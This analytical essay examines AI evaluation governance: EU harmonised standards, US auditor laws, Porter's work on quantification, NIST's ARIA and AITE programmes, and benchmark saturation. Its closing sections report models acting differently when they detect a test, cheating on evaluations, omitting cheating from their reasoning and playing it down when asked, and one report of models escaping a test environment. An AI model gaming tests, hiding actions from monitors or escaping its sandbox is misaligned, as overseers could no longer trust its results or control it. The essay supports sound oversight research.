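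In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again stressed the urgency of the overdue work at the committee's meeting the following month.

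The law firm CMS reports that the package also removed stages before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. They are right if consensus is meant in the committee's sense, since fewer interested parties can object. The effect on quality is less certain, because a few specialists might write a more accurate clause on robustness but miss a problem that outsiders would notice.

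The EU then postponed the rules themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the screening software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. AI in lifts and other products covered by existing EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

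### Private authors of public law

Private associations are writing the standards that will show most companies how to comply with the AI Act. Critics object that this gives those associations part of the elected legislators' job. The difficulty is greater than with standards for lifts or toys because, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out, the Act uses the methods of product safety law to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

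The objection is strongest in cases like the screening software. Engineers can work out how to measure the difference between two groups' rejection rates, but they have no special authority to decide how large an unexplained difference an employer may tolerate. If a harmonised standard specified a maximum difference, a company below it could claim the presumption of conformity, and the committee would have set a limit on unequal treatment that no parliament had voted on.

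Access is a related problem, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. ISO/IEC also reminded voters, on the ballot draft of part 2, that such drafts may become standards to which national regulations refer.

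Defenders reply that public authorities keep control. Legislators set the requirements, and a company may meet them without using a standard. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings to check the drafts against the Act, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. An authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity. Committees also have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and can revise a test method without a new law.

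The reply is persuasive for a subject such as record-keeping, where the Commission can compare a clause on logs with a fairly definite legal duty. It is weaker where the Act asks only for something "appropriate", which gives the Commission little to compare a clause with. The point that standards are voluntary also has limits, because a small company that can't afford lawyers to defend another method will probably follow the standard. *Implementation Challenges under the EU AI Act* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and Helsing, describes harmonised standards as the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by leaving measurement methods to the committees and setting the most contested limits itself, where voters can see who chose them.

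### New laws for auditors

American legislators have begun to regulate AI auditors before anyone has settled what those auditors should do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the new laws and proposals. It focuses on independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets specified criteria.

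| Law | What it introduces | Date | What it asks of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory annual audits of large frontier developers, concerning catastrophic risk | From 2028 | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Official designation of IVOs, which no company has to hire | Designation by 2028 | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
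| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | By 2029 | Registration |

Connecticut has also created a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives verification some of the legal value that harmonised standards have in the EU. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require audits every six months and call on CAISI to develop evaluation standards.

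"Documented methods" is a modest requirement, because an organisation could document a method thoroughly and apply it consistently even if the method didn't measure the risk. Kalkar and colleagues separate the competence of an evaluator from the validity of the method. They argue that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, and they consider widespread use and professional acceptance insufficient. They cite American nuclear regulators, whose guidance on computer models of reactor accidents includes comparing the predictions with experimental data.

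They propose that research bodies, universities or measurement institutes study whether methods work and publish the protocols. A standards-setting body would define the minimum for an IVO evaluation, including approved test methods, a report template and acceptable ways to treat uncertainty. Further obligations would follow as methods improved. A separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and inspect samples of their work.

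The proposal would work only if methods were validated before they were put on the approved list. Kalkar and colleagues name ISO/IEC as a key example of a standards-setting body, but an ISO/IEC committee can approve a method without any validation study. If the committee drew up the list first, auditors would have a common procedure, and regulators might assume that somebody had checked it. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in the subject, since their affiliations include Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Readers therefore have some reason to discount their case for a larger market in evaluation, but less reason to discount their warnings that the market lacks validated methods.

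Unsettled methods also make it easier for a company to shop around for a favorable auditor. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating for their securities from one agency could go to another. An AI company might choose between auditors in the same way, and also between methods that each auditor could defend. Kalkar and colleagues want a pooled fund, paid for by the companies, to assign the auditor. This would remove the company's choice, but the result could still depend on which auditor the company got.

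### What an auditor can certify without a settled method

An auditor can already certify some claims, as the screening software shows.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | Can an auditor certify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the software before release and investigated complaints | Records and interviews | Yes |
| This version rejected 30 of 100 suitable applicants in a test | The software, the applications and the scoring rule | Yes, for that version and those applications |
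| The software wrongly rejects fewer than 20% of suitable applicants in use | Applications that represent real use, and a reliable way to tell who is suitable | Only where these exist |
| The software is fair to applicants | A definition of fairness, evidence that the test measures it, and a limit | Not on technical grounds alone |

The same distinctions apply to an Illinois audit of a frontier model. The auditor could confirm that the developer had run the tests it described and reported the scores correctly. To confirm that the model gives criminals little help with a cyberattack, the auditor would need evidence linking those scores to real attacks.

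Assessors also have to agree on what they are assessing, because a model can behave differently with different tools or settings. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records the creation of a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write guidance on certification schemes for AI systems. An April 2026 list of new proposals from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) included a framework for describing an AI system as the object of conformity assessment. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a named version, a purpose and a set of users, and require a fresh review when any of them changes. This would make certificates more accurate but less useful to a company that updates its model every month.

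They also want auditors to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and to treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. Otherwise, an auditor who has to give a verdict would have a reason to answer an easier question, such as whether the paperwork is complete. But a legislature that makes audits compulsory must then decide what happens after such a result. Letting the developer carry on as before would allow it to benefit from the lack of good tests, while blocking the model would penalize it for a gap in the science that it may be unable to fill alone.

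## Numbers as a substitute for trust

An auditor who has to give a verdict without a reliable method would welcome a fixed rule to cite. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts turn to such rules when outsiders distrust their judgement and have the power to challenge it. If he is right, a precise rule for testing AI may reflect the pressure on the people who wrote it more than the state of the science.

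Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for following a rule so closely that the result doesn't depend on who applies it. The result can still be wrong, since everyone who follows a bad rule gets the same bad answer. In *Theodore Porter*, a summary of his work on his university's website, he describes "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". He adds that scientists did not always treat this kind of objectivity as an ideal, and came to do so partly by adapting to modern politics and administration.

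### Actuaries, French engineers and the Army Corps

In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament considered fixed rules for life insurance companies, so that the public could tell which ones were solvent. Leading actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, objected that a sound valuation took skilled judgement as well as mathematics, for instance about which table of death rates suited a company's customers. An 1870 law made companies publish their accounts and valuation methods but left the choice of method to the actuaries. Even experts who are good with numbers may therefore resist a numerical rule if they have enough standing.

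The French state's corps of civil engineers had even more standing. Its members came from elite schools, shared a training and had secure careers. In the nineteenth century they made sophisticated calculations of the costs and benefits of canals, bridges and railways, but they treated the results as an aid to their own decisions. Porter argues that advanced quantification doesn't by itself lead to mechanical rules.

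The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, was more exposed to outside challenge. According to the abstract of Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority early in the twentieth century, so it had little need to standardise its methods. Around 1940, railways and utility companies began to attack the figures. Cost-benefit rules offered public evidence that the Corps chose its projects fairly. Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) adds that engineers practised this kind of analysis before economists took it up, so the demand for a rule came before most of the theory that later justified it.

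A project needed a ratio of benefits to costs above 1.0, but the ratio was open to argument. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and prevents $9 million of flood damage. Its ratio is 0.9, and it fails. If the engineers also count $2 million in boating and fishing benefits, the ratio becomes 1.1 and the dam passes. The blog post *book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that people fought over how to quantify benefits and classify costs, and that assessments changed with the politics.

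Porter contrasts these officials with high-energy physicists, who belong to a small community and rely heavily on knowing whose work to trust. Physics is at least as mature as the planning of dams. His cases show that distrust can produce fixed rules where the science is weak, but a few well-chosen histories can't show how often this happens.

### What auditing and comparison add

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described the spread of audits through British public life and argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of control instead of its work. A hospital's auditor might check that managers meet every month to discuss infections, but not how many patients caught one. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", because they can reassure outsiders even when nobody has learned much about the work.

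Porter explains why people adopt a rule, while Power explains what they may fail to learn from checking compliance. An audit can be a ritual without using numbers, and a numerical rule can test the thing itself, as a lorry's weight limit does. In AI, the certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 fits Power's description fairly well, since the auditor mainly examines how a company manages its models. Marks (2026) similarly worries in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that a company can complete the process in NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework without understanding the evaluation.

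The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens studied a different step, commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) defines as turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale, as a price does. People sometimes refuse to do this. When planners proposed a dam that would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation in Arizona, many residents rejected the idea that money could stand for their land. Commensuration doesn't require the distrust Porter described, since a family choosing a flat may score each one out of ten just for its own use. CAISI did something similar when it combined mathematics and abstract reasoning into one estimate of a model's ability.

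### Who distrusts whom in AI testing

Porter's thesis can be broken into four premises, which hold to different degrees for AI:

1. Experts make decisions that matter to outsiders.
2. The outsiders distrust the experts' judgement and can challenge it.
3. The experts lack the standing to resist.
4. They therefore replace judgement with a rule that outsiders can check.

The first premise is easy to accept. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release, and buyers and regulators decide how to respond.

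There is also plenty of distrust, much of it directed at developers. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recall that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's staff had "fudged" the results of Llama 4 "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the announcement, and had agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

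The third premise often fails. Large AI developers have money, scarce expertise and control of the models, so they resemble the Victorian actuaries more than the Army Corps. Their trade groups have opposed prescriptive test methods, largely with success. NIST is weaker because it cannot regulate, but it also makes no decisions about companies' models that it would have to defend.

In a few cases, fixed numbers have replaced judgement. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to regulate, American enforcement agencies used the four-fifths rule to flag unequal hiring, and the EU code sets 20 business days as a normal minimum for evaluations. Each number gives officials something definite to cite in a dispute. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), which examines trust in corporate data projects, quotes Porter's description of the appeal: "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".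 But most official guidance on AI tests sets no such numbers, and two NIST programmes show how differently one agency can handle the same problem.

### ARIA: measuring people's judgements

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies what happens when people use an AI application. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) argues that accuracy is a poor guide to risk, because a system can do its job well and still cause harm. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

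The pilot had three scenarios: planning meals, planning trips, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. These were stand-ins for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information, and a tester can try to extract one without hurting anybody. An application that protects spoilers may not protect medical records, and Schwartz and colleagues say NIST must examine in each round how well the scenarios approximate the real risks.

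NIST tested each application at three levels. For the meal planner, they worked like this:

- **Model testing:** a script sent fixed requests, such as a recipe for hamburgers that suits someone with a nut allergy.
- **Red-teaming:** people tried to make the application suggest a forbidden ingredient or refuse a harmless request.
- **Field testing:** people planned a meal of their own, then rated how helpful and accurate the application had been.

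Refusing harmless requests counted as a violation, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

Trained annotators then read the conversations. Their instructions were to stick to the text and not guess at anyone's intentions, which is close to Porter's idea of taming the personal. But they also had to use their own judgement. They met to discuss hard cases and settle differences, and where they still disagreed, the design was to record both views instead of taking a majority vote.

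NIST (2025) reports 1,582 annotations by seven people across 508 conversations. When asked whether an application had violated its limits, the annotators initially answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. They were undecided in 15% of these answers, even with written criteria and reference material. Yeses made up 29% of the definite answers initially and 18% in the calibrated results (49 yeses and 218 noes), though the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

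#### From answers to a tree

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined the annotations with the testers' own ratings. They use a measurement tree, in which every score summarises the scores below it and a reader can trace the total back to single answers. The pilot's trees measure "validity and reliability risk", where validity means that the output met the requirements of its intended use, not that a test supports its interpretation. The calculation has five steps:

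1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Combine all the answers to each question.
3. Combine the question scores into one score for annotators and, where people used the application, one for testers.
4. Average those two to get a score for each level of testing.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

The last row of the table is not NIST's. It gives the result if step 5 had used the average.

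| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall if averaged | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Averaging the levels would lower the meal planner's score by a third, even with the same answers. Taking the highest score is reasonable because it stops strong results at one level from hiding weak results at another, but it also lets one level alone determine the total. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

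The people who used the meal planner were much happier with it, and their ratings produced a risk score of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may handle scripted requests poorly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. More testing could help distinguish between these explanations. But putting the users' satisfaction and the annotators' findings on one scale is commensuration, and it is hard to describe with an average a recipe that pleases nine people and endangers a tenth.

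NIST didn't rank the applications by score, because each did a different task and the trees don't yet include uncertainty. It also set no pass mark. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says "a single number" is often insufficient to describe a system's performance. According to the outlet, the evaluation plan makes clear that ARIA is not a certification programme.

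ARIA therefore fits Porter's thesis only in part. Its designers restrained individual judgement but didn't try to eliminate it. They could leave room for it partly because no company's right to sell a product depended on the result. If a regulator used the tree to approve applications, companies' lawyers would contest the choice between a maximum and an average, much as the railways contested the Corps' ratio.

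### AITE: keeping the questions secret

The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, is a more direct answer to distrust of developers. Under NIST's (2026) road map, outside organisations supply datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers can't see. NIST acts as a "neutral 3rd party" and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

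AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks in four phases and wants to automate it fully. For now, NIST warns against expecting scores on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the launch in the context of reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. That incident probably increased demand for independent tests, but it became public only days before the launch, so it can't be the reason NIST built the programme.

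Evaluators have a scientific reason to keep test data secret even if they trust every developer, because contamination can inflate an honest developer's score. Porter's thesis helps explain why a neutral agency should hold the data, but it doesn't explain why the data should be secret.

Anyone could redo the division from the Corps' published figures, but AITE's questions and answer key are secret. A developer who suspects mistakes in the key can't inspect it, and a buyer can't tell whether the questions resemble the buyer's own work. Both have to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data. Choosing the tests also takes judgement, since NIST will select the early data providers by how easily their tests fit into AITE and how much impact it expects from them.

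### Guidance that asks for reasons

Official guidance on AI testing contains far fewer mechanical rules than it would if distrust always pushed evaluators towards them. The Network's guidance asks evaluators to justify their choice of prompts and to read transcripts, and warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score. NIST gives similar advice. The drafters of the EU code even removed their performance indicators, although companies with strong reasons to contest the AI Office's decisions were watching.

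A defender of Porter could reply that the companies, like the actuaries, were strong enough to keep their discretion. That may be true of the EU code, where industry lobbied against burdensome requirements. But if we infer the experts' strength from how much discretion the rules leave them, no document could count against the thesis. To test it, a historian would need evidence of the experts' standing that is independent of the rules, such as their success in earlier disputes.

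The reasons for particular clauses also differ. Testers read transcripts because they have found broken tools and cheating that way. This is a practical discovery about AI tests, and the advice is good regardless of how strong either side is. Porter's thesis better explains a number such as 20 business days, which mainly helps people argue about whether a company allowed enough time.

A requirement to give reasons can also fail in the way Power described. A company could carefully justify every setting in writing, file thousands of transcripts and satisfy an auditor who reads none of them.

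### In defence of crude public rules

Suppose a city wants to buy a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit, and one bidder is a friend of the official in charge. If the official can choose on "overall quality", a losing company will struggle to prove favouritism. But the loser can check the marking if the city has promised to buy whichever chatbot answers the most of 500 published questions correctly, and can point to any correct answers that were marked wrong.

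The rule might still lead the city to choose the worse chatbot, perhaps one that answers the 500 test questions well but confuses actual users. The city accepts that risk to reduce the risk of a corrupt choice. This is reasonable when officials have a record of favouring friends, but not when the test barely resembles the job.

Relying on trusted experts has drawbacks too. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts American quantification with the British habit of leaving matters to reliable officials. It attributes the "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds. A crude count of sick animals would have given outsiders a basis for challenging the officials.

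This defence works only if both the formula and the inputs are public. The engineers who decided whether boating counted as a benefit could favour a dam while following the rule exactly. ARIA does well on this count because NIST published the scores for individual questions, so anybody who dislikes the maximum can calculate the average instead. AITE gives up some of this openness to keep its questions out of training data. It could recover some by letting independent reviewers inspect the answer keys in confidence, or by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

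### Benchmarks as instruments of power

Porter describes officials who use numbers to protect themselves, while Branford and Kraft are more concerned with companies that use them to gain an advantage. They argue that high scores on well-known benchmarks bring developers prestige, citations, trust and institutional influence. As competitive models become more expensive to build, these rewards go increasingly to industry-funded laboratories, which gain more influence over what everyone else tries to build.

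Their account of the harm draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her view, people are oppressed when social institutions limit their ability to develop and express themselves, even if nobody intends it. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarking involves four of her five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They say it harms smaller laboratories, marginalised researchers and users, among others, and they describe the low and unstable pay of many workers who write and label test questions. They call the injustice structural because it can arise from choices that are each defensible. For instance, a researcher who reports results on a popular benchmark because reviewers expect it makes that benchmark more popular.

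The evidence for bias in the questions is fairly concrete. Kraft and two colleagues earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and about Western places. If such a benchmark is presented as a measure of world knowledge, its scores will overstate how well a model serves someone in Nairobi. This is a failure of validity and possibly an injustice, and a better sample of questions would reduce both.

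Other parts of the critique go too far. Branford and Kraft write that many highly visible benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders from the debate. Companies gain from high scores, but that doesn't make the scores false, and a flawed test can still detect a real improvement. Branford and Kraft also present the AI Act as requiring benchmarking that decides whether high-risk systems may enter the market, but the Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness and leaves most of the detail to standards.

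A neutral tester could largely prevent cases like their two examples of suspect conduct, Llama 4 and FrontierMath, by running one fixed version of each model on questions its developer had never seen or paid for. But a neutral tester can't correct for a poor choice of subjects. A perfectly run leaderboard with 50 tests of programming and none of Swahili would still steer developers towards programming.

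Refusing to measure wouldn't necessarily help those with less power, because a small, unknown laboratory may have no other way to show buyers that its model is good. Giving more people a say in what to test looks more promising. AITE's track for data providers could do this, since a hospital or university could have leading models tested on its own problem without paying for the infrastructure. But NIST would have to make room for groups whose data are harder to handle, and in the early phases its selection criteria favour tests that are easy to add.

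## Whether evaluation methods are being standardised too early

The city that promised to buy the highest-scoring chatbot would be stuck if every bidder's chatbot answered all 500 questions correctly. Some well-known AI benchmarks have become that easy, or turned out to be faulty, within two years. An official text can take longer than that to write. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warns that a standard that tries to get ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". The argument against standardising AI tests now has three premises and a conclusion:

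1. Regulated companies will use whichever method an official text describes.
2. Researchers do not yet know the best methods.
3. Official texts change more slowly than the field does.
4. Codifying methods now will therefore keep companies using inferior ones.

### Will companies use the codified method?

The first premise is most plausible for harmonised standards, because a company that follows one is presumed compliant. American employers had a similar reason to follow the Uniform Guidelines, which kept the validity theory of the 1970s in force for decades.

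The incentive is weaker for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose tests change fastest. No harmonised standard covers these models yet, and the EU code allows for other methods. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, companies that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means should get credit for advancing the state of the art.

Companies can also settle on a test without any official standard, and stay attached to it as it ages. One apparent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model passes a task if its repair passes tests that the software's own programmers wrote. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the set became a standard measure in announcements of leading models.

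### What NIST considers ready

NIST's 2024 plan sorts possible subjects for AI standards into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | NIST's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Testing methods and metrics, terminology | Research gives a strong basis for standards on at least one part of each subject |
| Needs more scientific work or maturity | Test datasets, conformity assessment, energy use | People must agree what and how to test before they can agree on datasets, and assessors need a standard to assess against |
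| Needs foundational work | Techniques for explaining a model's output | Much of the basic research remains to be done |

This ranking contradicts the second premise less than it seems to, because scientific foundations were only one of NIST's four criteria for "ready". The others were a recognised need, the value of international participation and the benefit of acting quickly. NIST also listed parts of testing that may need more work before they are standardised, including red-teaming, studies of how AI affects people in realistic settings, and measurements of how well safeguards work. A company that wants to show its model won't help criminals break into a network would need several of these.

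NIST applied the criteria by judgement and acknowledged that the field needed a more rigorous way to assess readiness. It also said the ranking might need reassessing. However, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) contained only minor editorial updates, and NIST was still presenting the same three tiers in March 2026.

In 2024 NIST gave "demonstrating construct validity" as an example from its top tier, the testing methods with enough research behind them for a standard. CAISI has since published *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, whose list of open questions makes that tier look less settled. The list still includes how the people who design and use tests can develop construct validity. It also includes how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, when one model can reliably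 grade another, and how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations.

The two positions are compatible if a standard only requires testers to present evidence of validity. Psychologists have known for decades what kinds of evidence to look for, but nobody knows how much is enough to support a claim about cyberattacks. The second premise is right about which tests to trust and what their results mean, but wrong about much of the statistics.

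### Benchmarks and official texts compared by date

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, was useful for about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models. The scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced them from 50 to 43, but this can't explain most of the rise.

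SWE-bench Verified failed for other reasons. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. For example, some tests rejected correct repairs because the model had not used a function name that the task never mentioned. All the leading models OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

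The 138 audited problems were the difficult ones, so the other 362 probably contain fewer faults. But the faulty problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole set. If models could solve those only after seeing the answers, the highest score possible without seeing them would be about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its models, but Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

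OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* had introduced the benchmark in September 2025 as a harder test that was less open to contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the set. Some tests were too lax to catch an incomplete repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

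| Benchmark or text | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI's recommendation, February 2026 | Its withdrawal, July 2026 | 5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launch, July 2025 | Saturation, September 2026 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Release, August 2024 | OpenAI stops reporting scores, February 2026 | 18 |
| EU code of practice | Appointment of the chairs, autumn 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | About 9 |
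| The Network's first guidance | Launch of the Network, November 2024 | Completion, July 2026 | 20 |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | NIST cites it as forthcoming, July 2024 | First public draft, August 2026 | 25 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119, part 2 | Registration of the project, February 2022 | Publication, November 2025 | 45 |

Suppose a committee began a technical specification in August 2024 and named SWE-bench Verified as the test of coding ability. If it took the 36 months that ISO/IEC normally allow, the specification would appear in August 2027, a year and a half after OpenAI abandoned the test.

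Drafting standards faster makes it harder to consult widely. NIST reports that people involved in AI standards have repeatedly asked for standards on some subjects as soon as possible, and for contributions from a very wide range of experts. NIST hopes its Zero Drafts project can provide both. But someone has to answer the comments from each new group of experts, and the project's first full text appeared 16 months after the project was announced.

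The dates support the third premise for named benchmarks, but a method can outlast any one benchmark. Wilson's formula has worked since 1927, and having several engineers check each task independently was good advice for both SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and SWE-bench Pro in 2026. The right amount of checking is harder to specify. A standard that required three reviewers would have looked strict in 2024. OpenAI would have met it, because three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet the later audit still found dozens of faulty problems.

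### Two problems that no text has solved

#### Models that notice a test

A model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests it is being tested. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test requests, the tester will measure a refusal rate of about 97%. Criminals whose requests don't resemble a test will succeed 10% of the time, more than three times as often as the tester would expect.

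The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report when a model writes that it has noticed a test, and to discuss how this could affect the results. But a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. The Network's members describe measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research. Counting written remarks therefore gives only a minimum rate, and nobody can reliably tell how much higher the true rate is.

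#### Models that take shortcuts

A model can also get a high score without doing the task as intended. CAISI distinguishes finding the answer during the test, for example on the internet, from satisfying the marking program without solving the problem. In one of its tests, a model was supposed to disable a server through a particular software flaw. The model used a cruder method unrelated to the flaw, and the marking program counted it as a success.

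CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, passed five of 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the fault. CAISI reviewed old evaluation records with an automated tool, which could have missed some cases.

UK AISI published a larger count in July 2026. In its tests, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

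| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points if the runs are independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could account for the order of the three OpenAI models. The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and they are minimums because the model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some. UK AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published result.

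Two simple checks for cheating worked badly. When UK AISI asked models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it writes any, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. If a 2024 guideline had told evaluators to look for cheating in a model's reasoning, it would already be inadequate, so procedures can go out of date as well as benchmarks.

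The Network's guidance recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts with other models. These precautions make shortcuts harder to take and easier to find, but a company that follows every recommendation still can't be sure that its model got its score without them. UK AISI expects that its own combination of human review and automated monitoring may become less effective as models improve.

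### The case for writing texts now

Without a common standard, each developer chooses its own tests and decides when to drop them. OpenAI gave good reasons for abandoning both coding benchmarks and published its evidence. Another company might drop a test because a rival had overtaken it, but say the test was flawed. A standard could require developers to announce in advance which tests they will report and to explain any later change, which would be useful whichever tests turn out to be best.

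Shortcuts also strengthen the case for common rules because, as NIST (2025) points out, they put models that solve tasks properly at a disadvantage. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks properly, while model B solves 55 and finds the answers to another ten online. Model B scores 65 to model A's 60 unless the testers forbid searching or discount those answers. NIST therefore recommends standard rules for what an agent may do on each benchmark. Testers would benefit from shared rules even if researchers later improved them.

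Official texts can fix the procedure and reporting while leaving the choice of test open. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators of the most advanced models must choose their own benchmarks but should first check whether the scores are saturated. NIST's AITE programme likewise keeps its basic procedure while adding new datasets and tasks, PYMNTS reports. NIST argued in 2024 that texts about process are especially important when no measurements are good enough to support performance standards.

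The drawback is that a company can follow a good procedure but use a weak test, such as a saturated benchmark. Readers could at least see which test the company had chosen and object to it. Objecting would be harder if an official text had approved the test by name.

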